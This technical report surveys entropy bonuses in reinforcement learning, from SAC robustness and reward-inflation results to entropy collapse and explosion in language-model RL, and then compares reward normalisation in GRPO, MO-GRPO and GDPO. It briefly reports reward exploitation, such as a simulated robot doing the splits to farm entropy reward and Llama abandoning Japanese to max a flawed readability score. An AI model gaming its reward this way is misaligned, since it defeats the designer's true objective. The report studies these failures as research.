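### Entropy in the value estimate and in the policy update

Even when SAC-AdaEnt's policy learns from the plain critic, its update still includes a term that favours randomness in the current situation. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, by Yu and colleagues, compares this term, which it calls the entropy cost, with the entropy term in the value estimate, which it calls the entropy reward. The entropy cost makes the agent less certain about its current choice, while the entropy reward makes it seek out situations where it can act randomly later.

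In the problem with the good and bad states, the entropy cost alone would do much less harm. Without entropy in the values, the first decision is between states worth about 0.99 and −0.99, and the exponential formula with α = 1 gives the good state a probability of 88% instead of 43%. Because the good state is now the more probable choice, a designer could remove the remaining mistakes by switching off the randomness after training.

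Yu and colleagues found a further problem in tasks that can end. An agent collects an entropy reward at every step until the task ends, so a positive entropy reward encourages it to keep going. They call this reward inflation. In their simplest example, an agent on a chain of five positions loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the last one. To move right, it must choose an action from the top tenth of the range. An agent that acts uniformly at random has an entropy of about 0.7 nats, so with α = 0.2 it gains 0.14 points per step. After the 0.05-point penalty, each step is worth 0.09 points, and the agent does best by never finishing. Negative entropy has the opposite effect and can make an agent end a task too early.

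The researchers tested two remedies. SACLite removes the entropy reward and keeps only the entropy cost. SACZero keeps both but subtracts a running average from the entropy reward so it averages zero. On the chain with a fixed α, ordinary SAC made hardly any progress, while both variants succeeded. With α tuned automatically, SAC eventually solved the task but took longer. When they changed the task so that it never ended, all three did equally well.

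The same thing happened to a simulated two-legged robot, which earns points for walking and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million steps of training, SAC had learned to do the splits and stay in place, which kept the episode going and let it collect more entropy reward. Tuning soon made that reward very small, but the robot was still struggling to improve at two million steps. SACLite and SACZero both got past this behaviour quickly. A bonus can therefore still hinder learning after it fades, as with the novelty bonuses in the previous section.

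Reward inflation doesn't explain all the failures. SAC also did much worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks that never end, pushing a box and picking one up. Yu and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the average entropy reward changes with α, so the critic has to learn a moving target. The other is that the entropy reward may obscure the task reward. SACZero fixes the first problem but not the second. It matched SACLite at pushing, which suggests that the moving target caused SAC's failure there. It did worse than SACLite at picking up, where both explanations seem to apply.

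Adding an entropy reward also caused problems when other rewards already competed. In six navigation tasks, an agent had to reach a goal while breaking a safety rule no more than once in 2,000 steps, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusted the weight on the rule. SACLite and SACZero met the limit in all six tasks by the end of training. SAC learned more slowly in four tasks, and in the other two it struggled to reach the goal and still broke the rule too often. Yu and colleagues attribute SAC's difficulties to unstable learning targets, since the multiplier was already changing the values that the critic had to learn.

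The entropy reward was often harmless. All three versions performed about equally on four standard walking and running tasks, and SAC matched SACLite on five of eight tasks from another collection. Yu and colleagues still recommend removing entropy from the value estimate, or at least giving it an average of zero, because it rarely helped and sometimes seriously hurt performance.

### Smoother training

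One argument for an entropy bonus is that it makes good policies easier to find. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested this on a five-by-five grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not affect the results. Even so, about 25% of random starting points led to a policy that went to the smaller reward. None did with an entropy bonus that shrank during training.

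Under the task reward alone, the policies between the two solutions performed poorly, and the worse solution lay in a flat region where no small change helped. The entropy bonus and more random actions opened a path from the worse solution to the better one.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained simulated robots with different amounts of randomness and tested them with the randomness switched off. In Hopper and Walker, the more random policies could be trained with larger steps and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times as high. In HalfCheetah, randomness made little difference to the final result. They ran each setting only five times and caution that small differences may not be meaningful.

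These results support using entropy during training, but they don't show that the objective should include it. In the grid experiment the bonus shrank over time, and in the robot experiments the researchers set the amount of randomness directly instead of rewarding it.

### Robustness

A designer may also want randomness because it can help a policy keep working when conditions change. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained agents to push a puck to a goal and then placed an obstacle in the way. The ordinary agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got around it.

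In another test, the agents had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst direction to move the hole. Both agents succeeded after smaller shifts and failed after larger ones, but only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. In a third task, the maximum-entropy agent acted less randomly near penalised areas and more randomly in open space. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary agent's actions helped it get round a new obstacle but also sent it into the penalised areas. A maximum-entropy policy can therefore act precisely where it needs to, at least when the penalty for mistakes is large compared with α.

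Eysenbach and Levine prove two theorems that help explain this. The first shows that the maximum-entropy objective equals the worst return the policy could get over a certain set of similar reward functions. The second covers changes in how the environment responds to actions. To be robust to these changes for a reward r, the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward, (1 ÷ T) × ln r plus the entropy of the next situation, where T is the number of steps. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee robustness for the reward that the agent trains on. The entropy of the next situation is also hard to estimate unless the environment is equally random everywhere.

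Robustness depends on α. The set of changes covered by the second theorem grows with the policy's entropy, and when the researchers moved the puck partway through a run, only the agent with the largest α coped with the bigger shifts. But a larger α also makes the agent more likely to prefer a state where its actions don't matter, so robustness trades off against precision.

If the designer's true objective includes performance under disturbances, a lower score in undisturbed conditions may be acceptable, just as lower accuracy was acceptable in exchange for brevity. But robustness may not require rewarding entropy in the value estimate. Yu and colleagues repeated the navigation test with an obstacle that had been absent during training. SACLite averaged 9.68 points over 500 episodes and SAC averaged 9.46, where the best possible score without the obstacle was about 10.3. They call this evidence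 preliminary, and the difference is small, but in this task the entropy cost alone was enough for robustness.

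## Why entropy bonuses are hard to set for language models

Researchers have found the entropy coefficient much harder to set for language models than for the agents in the previous section, which mostly chose among a few continuous movements. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, often thousands of times per answer. If the coefficient is too small, the policy becomes nearly deterministic early in training and stops exploring, which is called entropy collapse. If it is too large, the policy drifts into random text, which is called entropy explosion.

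### Why the task reward lowers entropy

Models tend to be right when they are confident, so rewarding correct answers mostly makes likely choices likelier. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance. For a simplified policy and one common type of update,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(ln π(a), A(a))

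where η is the learning rate, A(a) is the advantage of action a, and the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when probable actions tend to have higher advantages than improbable ones.

Suppose the question-answering model answers carefully 80% of the time, answers briefly 10% and guesses 10%. The average true objective is 0.83, so the advantages are +0.02, +0.07 and −0.23, respectively. The covariance is +0.033, and entropy falls. Reinforcing the brief style, which is rare and good, would raise entropy by itself, but suppressing guesses, which are rare and bad, lowers it more. Once the guesses have gone and the model is careful 90% of the time, the covariance is −0.010, and entropy rises for a while as the brief style spreads.

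Cui and colleagues saw no such recovery in practice. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. They also trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

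In these runs, two fitted numbers, a and b, were enough to relate the validation score R to the entropy H:

R = −a × e^H + b

The score reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy reaches zero. According to the formula, lowering entropy from 0.5 nats to 0.1 adds 0.54a to the score, while lowering it from 0.1 to zero adds only 0.11a. From the first 36 training steps, the researchers predicted the Qwen2.5 models' final scores with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

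The close fit doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau, because a model that has learned all it can from its data would also be accurate and confident. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other projects saw different patterns, and when they controlled entropy directly, they found no relationship between its level and performance.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that the gradient of the task reward can't be larger than twice the policy's total entropy. Once entropy collapses and the policy is nearly deterministic, it therefore barely changes, whether its answers are right or wrong. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes this happening to the first of five versions of an agent that answers questions by searching. Its entropy fell from about 0.188 nats to 0.070 over 250 steps. The answers in each group became alike and earned similar rewards,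 so their advantages shrank towards zero and learning stalled.

### Why a bonus overshoots

The obvious remedy is to reward entropy, but a large vocabulary makes entropy very cheap to produce. Suppose a model is almost certain of the next token and there are 150,000 others. Moving 1% of the probability to the others, spread evenly, raises the entropy at that position by

h(0.01) + 0.01 × ln 150,000 = 0.056 + 0.119 = 0.175 nats

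where h(d) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities d and 1 − d. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this expression as the most entropy a policy can have when its favourite token keeps the remaining probability. Moving the same 1% to a single sensible alternative would gain only 0.056 nats, so the bonus favours spreading probability over nonsense.

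If an entropy bonus moves even 1% of the probability at each position to stray tokens, a 1,000-token answer has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.00004, of avoiding them all.

Suppose one stray token always spoils the answer, a correct answer earns 1 point, and α is 0.005. Over 1,000 tokens, the entropy bonus from the leak is 0.005 × 0.175 × 1,000 = 0.88 points, nearly as much as the reward for being correct every time. Choosing every token at random earns about 60 points. Many implementations average the entropy over the tokens instead of summing it, but GRPO's original formula also averages the task term, so the balance between the two terms is similar.

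The same example suggests why an explosion can be sudden. While the leak at each position is below about 0.24%, a slight increase loses more reward from correct answers than it gains from entropy. Above that threshold, the reverse is true, because by then only about 9% of answers are still correct. With α = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.4%. Real answers can still be correct despite some odd words, so these thresholds are only illustrative. But once every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero and nothing counteracts the entropy bonus.

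Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, used a question from the AIME mathematics competition to examine a model whose entropy had exploded. Before training, a few sensible words shared almost all the probability for the first token. Afterwards, the probability was spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. Almost every later position was also highly random, while the original model had only a few such positions, often at words such as "Then" that steer the reasoning. The researchers suspect that each strange token makes the next one harder to predict.

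Shen reaches a similar conclusion from theory. The previous section limited the loss to α times the largest total entropy. Here that limit is the same 60 points, so it guarantees nothing about a reward that can't exceed 1. Shen's version of the limit is lower when many answers are optimal. In a small test with 100,000 actions, an ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were.

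### What happened at each setting

*Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's paper on its first reasoning models, reports that entropy moved in opposite directions on different data under the same bonus coefficient. When Mistral trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, entropy fell despite the bonus, but it exploded when the data also included code. Mistral doesn't give the coefficient or explain the difference. The lower covariance on hard prompts may explain it. If adding code made the data harder for the model, the task reward would have pushed entropy down less, and the bonus could have raised it more easily.

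In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an easy set of school mathematics problems and on a harder set from competitions. A larger entropy coefficient raised accuracy on the hard set, up to a point, but lowered it on the easy set.

| Study | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 0.0001 and 0.001 | Little effect on entropy |
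| Cui and colleagues | 0.005 | Stable entropy, but no better accuracy than the other runs |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.01 | Explosion |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.001 | No explosion |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.005 | Explosion at step 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.1 | Sudden loss of accuracy and much longer answers on both datasets |

A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady in one study and destroyed a model within 40 steps in another, so copying a published value is risky, even when both models are trained on mathematics.

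### Can a fixed coefficient work?

Verma argues that a global entropy bonus has "no stable setting". In versions 2 and 3 of the search agent, a small bonus failed to prevent collapse and a large one turned the output into noise. In Verma's account, no value in between can work for long, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training while the coefficient stays the same. A bonus that balances this pressure at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

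There is good evidence that the pressure changes during training. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was large at first, then settled at a lower level. When Shen trained a model using GRPO with a constant bonus, its entropy was steady early on but fluctuated sharply after step 200, while performance levelled off.

However, a constant bonus doesn't always fail. Even with a fixed coefficient, its effect depends on how the policy currently spreads its probability. For any given set of action values, the exponential formula in the previous section gives a policy at which the bonus and the task reward balance. That policy changes as the model learns, but a slow change may be harmless. The run at 0.005 in the table was stable. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model with an ordinary bonus to the end, and its average accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% without one.

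Verma's evidence comes from one practitioner's runs with one agent, and the published entropy curves are interpolated between a few logged values. Together, these results support the narrower claim that a coefficient that works in one setting may fail in another, and that a run that starts out stable may not stay stable. The stable runs hardly improved accuracy, so they also give little reason to search for the right constant.

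### Adjusting the coefficient during training

Soft actor-critic adjusts its entropy coefficient, α, to meet a target. Zhang and colleagues adapt this idea to language models in Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), which raises or lowers α by a fixed amount after each step.

The target is a fraction of the model's initial entropy because no single number suits every model. An earlier project that Zhang and colleagues cite used a target of 0.2 nats. The first version of Verma's agent had an initial entropy of 0.188, already below that target, while a model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) started at 0.366.

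AER also gives a larger bonus on questions the model finds hard. The coefficient for a question is

α × max(0, ρ − accuracy) ÷ ρ

where accuracy is the share of correct answers in the group and ρ is a threshold. If ρ is 0.5, a question that the model answers correctly a quarter of the time gets half the full coefficient, and one that it answers correctly at least half the time gets none. This follows from the finding that a bonus helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones.

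*EntroPIC* describes a controller that responds to accumulated past errors as well as the current one, which helps it remove a persistent gap between entropy and its target. The controller adjusts the weights of training samples instead of adding a bonus, for example by reducing the weight of successful tokens that were already very probable.

### Rewarding only useful randomness

Controlling total entropy doesn't ensure that the randomness is useful. A policy can reach its entropy target by splitting probability between two sensible methods or by spreading it over thousands of meaningless tokens.

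Shen addresses this with AEnt, which calculates a "clamped" entropy over only the most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Leaking 1% of the probability evenly to tokens outside this set leaves the clamped entropy unchanged, so it earns no bonus. AEnt raises the bonus's coefficient when the clamped entropy drops below a lower limit and reduces it when the entropy exceeds an upper one. It also limits the coefficient itself, so that a sudden swing in entropy can't push it too far. In the test with 100,000 actions, the clamped bonus helped even when 5 or fewer were optimal. Shen also reports consistent gains over the baselines on several mathematics benchmarks.

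SIREN, a method from Jiang and colleagues, also ignores improbable tokens. It measures entropy only at the positions in each answer where the model was most uncertain, which are often the points where the reasoning could take a different direction. It penalises the squared difference between this entropy and its initial value, so unlike a bonus that rewards as much entropy as possible, it pushes entropy down when it gets too high.

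*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage instead. Tokens the model wrote while uncertain get extra credit, up to a limit. The method treats this credit as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient, so the gradient doesn't reward the model simply for flattening its probabilities.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Other methods leave entropy out of the objective and change how the task reward updates the policy. PPO and GRPO clip their updates, so they stop rewarding a change in a token's probability beyond a certain ratio. This holds back rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual limit of 20%, a token that starts at 1% is rewarded for increasing only until it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach the limit, since 20% more would be 108%.

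Asymmetric clipping, or clip-higher, raises only the upper limit, typically to 28%. Mistral chose it over an entropy bonus because it worked well on both datasets, keeping entropy up on mathematics and letting it fall on mathematics plus code. But it also needed tuning, and *Magistral* reports that the company adjusted the limit between 26% and 28% during training to keep entropy stable. In Verma's fourth version, clip-higher delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Cui and colleagues found that it helped early in training, but the run then became unstable and performance declined.

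Cui and colleagues propose two methods that act on the covariance directly. For each token in a batch, they calculate

(ln π − average ln π) × (A − average A)

where π is the probability of the token and A is its advantage. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average value was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov randomly picks a few tokens with values between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02% of the batch, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov puts a penalty on changing the tokens with the highest values.

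Clip-Cov's formula suggests that, when entropy is low, the method works mainly by preventing training from suppressing rare tokens in bad answers. Verma instead explains it as a restraint on tokens that the model already favours and training keeps reinforcing. For example, if the average of ln π is −0.3 and each prompt has eight answers, a token that the model is certain of can score at most about 0.8, which is below the lower bound of 1. A token with a probability of 1% in an answer with an advantage of −1 scores 4.3.

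Verma's fifth version, a 4-billion-parameter agent, used Clip-Cov with the same settings, kept clip-higher and set the entropy coefficient to zero. Its entropy settled near 0.73 nats, then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. Over the last 250 steps, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one question-answering benchmark and 5.6 on another. The run doesn't show what Clip-Cov would have achieved without clip-higher.

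### How the methods compare

The table gives average accuracy in percent from three of the studies, each of which tested several methods on mathematics. The benchmarks differ between studies, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. The baseline is GRPO, except that Jiang and colleagues used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | Cui and colleagues, 7B | Cui and colleagues, 32B | Jiang and colleagues, 7B | Zhang and colleagues, 4B | Zhang and colleagues, 8B |
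|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.6 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary bonus | – | – | 44.5 | – | – |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | – | 45.3 | 51.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 43.0 | 50.1 | 55.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Entropy in the advantage | – | – | 43.5 | 40.7 | 46.3 |
| SIREN | – | – | 46.1 | – | – |
| AER | – | – | – | 51.1 | 55.4 |

In every column, the best method is one that the study's own researchers proposed and may have tuned more carefully than its rivals. Clip-Cov beat the baseline by 6.2 points in one test and trailed it by 1.2 points in another. AER's lead over Clip-Cov is only 1.0 and 0.4 points, so these results don't show that an adaptive bonus works better than changing the update and using no bonus. SIREN's advantage is clearer when the model answers each question many times and is graded on its most common answer. In that case,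 SIREN scored 54.6% and the ordinary bonus scored 49.2%.

Longer runs may give different results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov. The model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around that time, most groups had no differences in reward for the model to learn from, and there were no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Because Clip-Cov only removes parts of the task update, it can do little when almost every answer fails.

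### Whether training needs a bonus

Researchers disagree about whether to use an entropy bonus. Cui and colleagues think training has to control entropy, but that there are better tools than a bonus. They and Mistral also rejected using a KL penalty to control entropy. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the penalty kept entropy stable but reduced performance. Zhang and colleagues reply that the bonus has an undeserved bad reputation because of fixed coefficients, and Shen likewise defends a bonus that is clamped and adaptive.

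*Not All Entropy Is Equal* concludes that the overall level of entropy is an ambiguous diagnostic and that training shouldn't try to maximise it. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 3-billion-parameter model still scored 61.0% on MATH500 and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0%. Methods that preserved more entropy were not consistently more accurate.

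*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lowers entropy on purpose. After training 13,440 models, the researchers report that minimising entropy for 10 steps on a single unlabelled example can match or exceed the gains from reinforcement learning with thousands of examples and carefully designed rewards.

Despite this result, models may still need to explore later in training. Cui and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is well calibrated early on, so strengthening its existing preferences is fairly safe at that stage. Ten steps of entropy minimisation may capture much of that early gain, but they are too few to show whether a model that must keep improving for thousands of steps would run out of new answers to try.

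## Why the written weights are not the weights that act

A policy update responds to differences between answers, so a reward term's effective weight depends on both its written weight and how its scores vary. If every answer in a group gets the same brevity score, brevity has no influence on that update, whatever its written weight.

### Rewards that vary more count for more

Ichihara and colleagues work out how closely GRPO's advantages follow each reward in a plain sum. For a very large group of answers, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

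(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) ÷ (σ × σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. A correlation near 1 means that training favours almost exactly the answers that score well on that reward. A correlation near 0 means that the reward hardly matters.

If two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added with equal weights, the total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the total is 1 ÷ 5.10 = 0.20, and the second's is 5 ÷ 5.10 = 0.98. To give the two rewards equal influence, the designer would have to put a weight of 5 on the first and keep a weight of 1 on the second.

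The imbalance is worse when the rewards are negatively correlated. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, their covariance is −2.5 and the total has a standard deviation of 4.58. The second reward's correlation with the advantage is still 0.98, but the first one's is −0.33. Training then tends to push the first reward down, even though its written weight is positive and equal to the other's.

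A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of answers that earn it. This is 0.5 when half the answers earn the reward, but only about 0.1 when 1% or 99% do. With equal weights, a reward that half the answers earn therefore has about five times the influence of one that 1% or 99% earn.

As a remedy, Ichihara and colleagues propose Multi-Objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), which subtracts each reward's group mean, divides by that reward's standard deviation, and then sums the results. With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1 ÷ √K with the advantage, so the correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 both become 0.71. In the example with opposed rewards, both correlations become 0.5.

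Ichihara and colleagues ran their Japanese translation experiment on Sarashina and two other models. The experiment rewarded accuracy and readability, and the readability reward varied more. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's. GPT-4o-mini's preferences were not part of the reward.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained |
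|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and Llama, the most extreme case, eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs, which should have been a Japanese translation, scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for accuracy. For the other two models, the judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's output to the untrained model's despite the lower accuracy scores, so only Llama's result was clearly a failure.

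Llama's failure had two causes, a dominant reward and a faulty one. In a similar test with Chinese, GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. The researchers then repaired the readability score by adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language. This removed most of the difference between the methods, as the share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates were 71.5% and 74.0%.

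Normalising within each group may not be essential either. The researchers also measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, on older data, and kept those values fixed throughout training. Accuracy again held up, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale for each reward is what matters. However, fixed values may not suit new data.

### Different results with the same advantage

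Liu and colleagues trace the problem to lost information. In their simplest example, the model gives two responses to each question, and each response can earn two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a gap of 1 and a gap of 2. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the version used earlier in this report. A response that earns both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that earns a single reward.

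Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), first normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages across the whole batch of questions, so that updates don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

Separate normalisation can also distinguish a correct long answer from a wrong short one, which receive the same total reward when correctness and brevity have equal weights. Suppose a group of four contains one correct long answer, two wrong short ones and one wrong long one. GRPO gives the correct answer and the two short ones the same advantage. After separate normalisation, the correct answer's advantage is about 1.7 times that of each short one, because fewer answers in the group are correct than short.

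GDPO does not break a tie when two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response in the group. The normalised scores for one reward are then exactly the negatives of those for the other, so they cancel. With equal weights, this happens for three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would recover a signal from them.

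The researchers tested GDPO by training small Qwen models to call software tools. A format reward gave 1 point for the required structure, and a correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
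| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With 3 billion parameters, the gains were smaller. GDPO reached 40.9% accuracy and 82.2% correct format, compared with 39.2% and 81.6% for GRPO.

Removing GRPO's division is a simpler way to keep the difference between totals of 1 and 2, but here it destroyed the format entirely. It also leaves the variance problem unsolved, because dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number doesn't change their correlation with each reward. In the Japanese translation test, GRPO without the division did less harm than ordinary GRPO, but the judge still preferred the trained Llama's output to the untrained model's only 42.6% of the time.

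Liu and colleagues interpret the 0% result as a sign of instability. The reward ranges suggest a more specific reason. Two responses can differ by 6 points in correctness but by only 1 in format. When the responses to a question are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO's division enlarges that small difference to the usual size. Without the division, such questions have little influence compared with questions where correctness differs.

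A training run in another study, *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. The run used ordinary GRPO on the same task. Correctness rose for 25 to 30 steps and then levelled off. The format reward stayed near zero during that rise and improved quickly only afterwards, when the responses in a group no longer differed much in correctness.

### Easy rewards move first

In the mathematics experiment of Liu and colleagues, the length reward rose and correctness dropped early on with both GRPO and GDPO, so normalising the rewards separately did not stop the easy reward from rising first.

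One reason is that a group provides information about a reward only if its responses score differently. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses has about a 15% chance of containing both right and wrong answers. The other 85% of groups contain no difference in correctness to learn from or normalise. If half of the responses are within the length limit, almost every group provides information about length. A model can probably also learn to shorten its responses in much the same way on every question, whereas each kind of problem may need its own method.

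The researchers tried to correct the imbalance in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on the length reward. On AIME problems, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Reducing it from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently make answers longer. The share of over-long answers on AIME clearly rose with both methods only when the weight was 0.25.

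A range of weights can share the same best policy even when training works perfectly, so difficulty is not the only possible explanation. However, the length weight had a steadier effect once the researchers gave the length reward only for correct answers, which supports their view that the model had been learning the easy reward at the expense of the hard one.

The cost was greatest on the hardest problems. The table gives accuracy on AIME when the length reward did not depend on correctness.

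| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

On one of the five benchmarks, all six models did worse than before this round of training, even though correctness was one of their two rewards. The models had also written the most on this benchmark, with 71% to 92% of their answers exceeding the 4,000-token limit. On the other four benchmarks, 20 of the 24 results improved, so an average over all five would have hidden most of the damage.

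### What separate normalisation gets wrong

Normalising each reward separately makes sense if the units are arbitrary, as they are for a readability score and a translation metric, but it can do harm if the designer chose the units and weights deliberately.

Suppose the designer wants correctness + 0.5 × brevity, and that within a group correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and brevity one of 0.1. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so the advantage is proportional to

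correctness ÷ 0.5 + 0.5 × brevity ÷ 0.1 = 2 × correctness + 5 × brevity

A point of brevity is now worth 2.5 points of correctness instead of 0.5. For the three answering styles, guessing becomes the best policy at a weight of 1.25, well below 2.5. GRPO divides the whole sum by one number, so it keeps the designer's relative weights within each group. The reward with the larger spread then dominates, but this is not a fault, because the answers differ most in value on that reward.

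The same property makes it easy to set a weight that does nothing. Multiplying a reward by 10 or by 0.1 before MO-GRPO normalises it leaves the advantages unchanged, because the division cancels the scaling. A weight has an effect only if it is applied after normalisation, as in GDPO. Ichihara and colleagues used equal weights throughout, and acknowledge that this can be a problem when one objective, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

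If two rewards are strongly opposed, giving them equal influence can also stop the model from learning. When the two are normalised separately, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2) with the advantage, where ρ is the correlation between the rewards. This falls to zero as ρ approaches −1. Ichihara and colleagues came close to this case when they trained models to follow instructions using two rewards, a learned one that tends to favour long answers and one for matching a reference length. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen's learned reward from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards are important, but a designer willing to trade some length accuracy for better answers would have gained nothing from training with MO-GRPO.

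Separate normalisation can also amplify noise. As a model masters a reward, the remaining differences in its scores may be mostly random, and normalisation enlarges them. An example from He and colleagues has four responses. On the mastered reward, two responses differ from the average by 0.05 in opposite directions, which becomes ±1.41 after normalisation. On the other reward, only one response has made any progress, and it gets +1.73 while the rest get −0.58. If that response was the one below average on the mastered reward, its total is 0.32. The response above average on the mastered reward gets 0.84, so training favours it more. Without separate normalisation, the response that made progress would have come first as long as its gain was large enough.

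Ordinary GRPO fails in a second example, where the policy has already mastered one reward and a response makes the first small gain on the other. Random differences of 0.03 on the mastered reward exactly cancel that gain, so the response gets an advantage of zero, while a response that scored higher on the mastered reward by chance gets 1.63.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the same enlargement affects failures that may be genuine. Suppose half of 16 responses are correct, and all but one have the right format. After separate normalisation, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, while the format error scores −3.87 and correct format scores 0.26. If the response with the format error has a correct answer, its total is −2.87, compared with −0.74 for a wrong answer in the right format. Under GRPO with equal weights, the two would tie. At a 99% format success rate, about 85% of groups of 16 contain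 no format error, so format has no influence in them, but in the rest a single format error can outweigh a correct answer.

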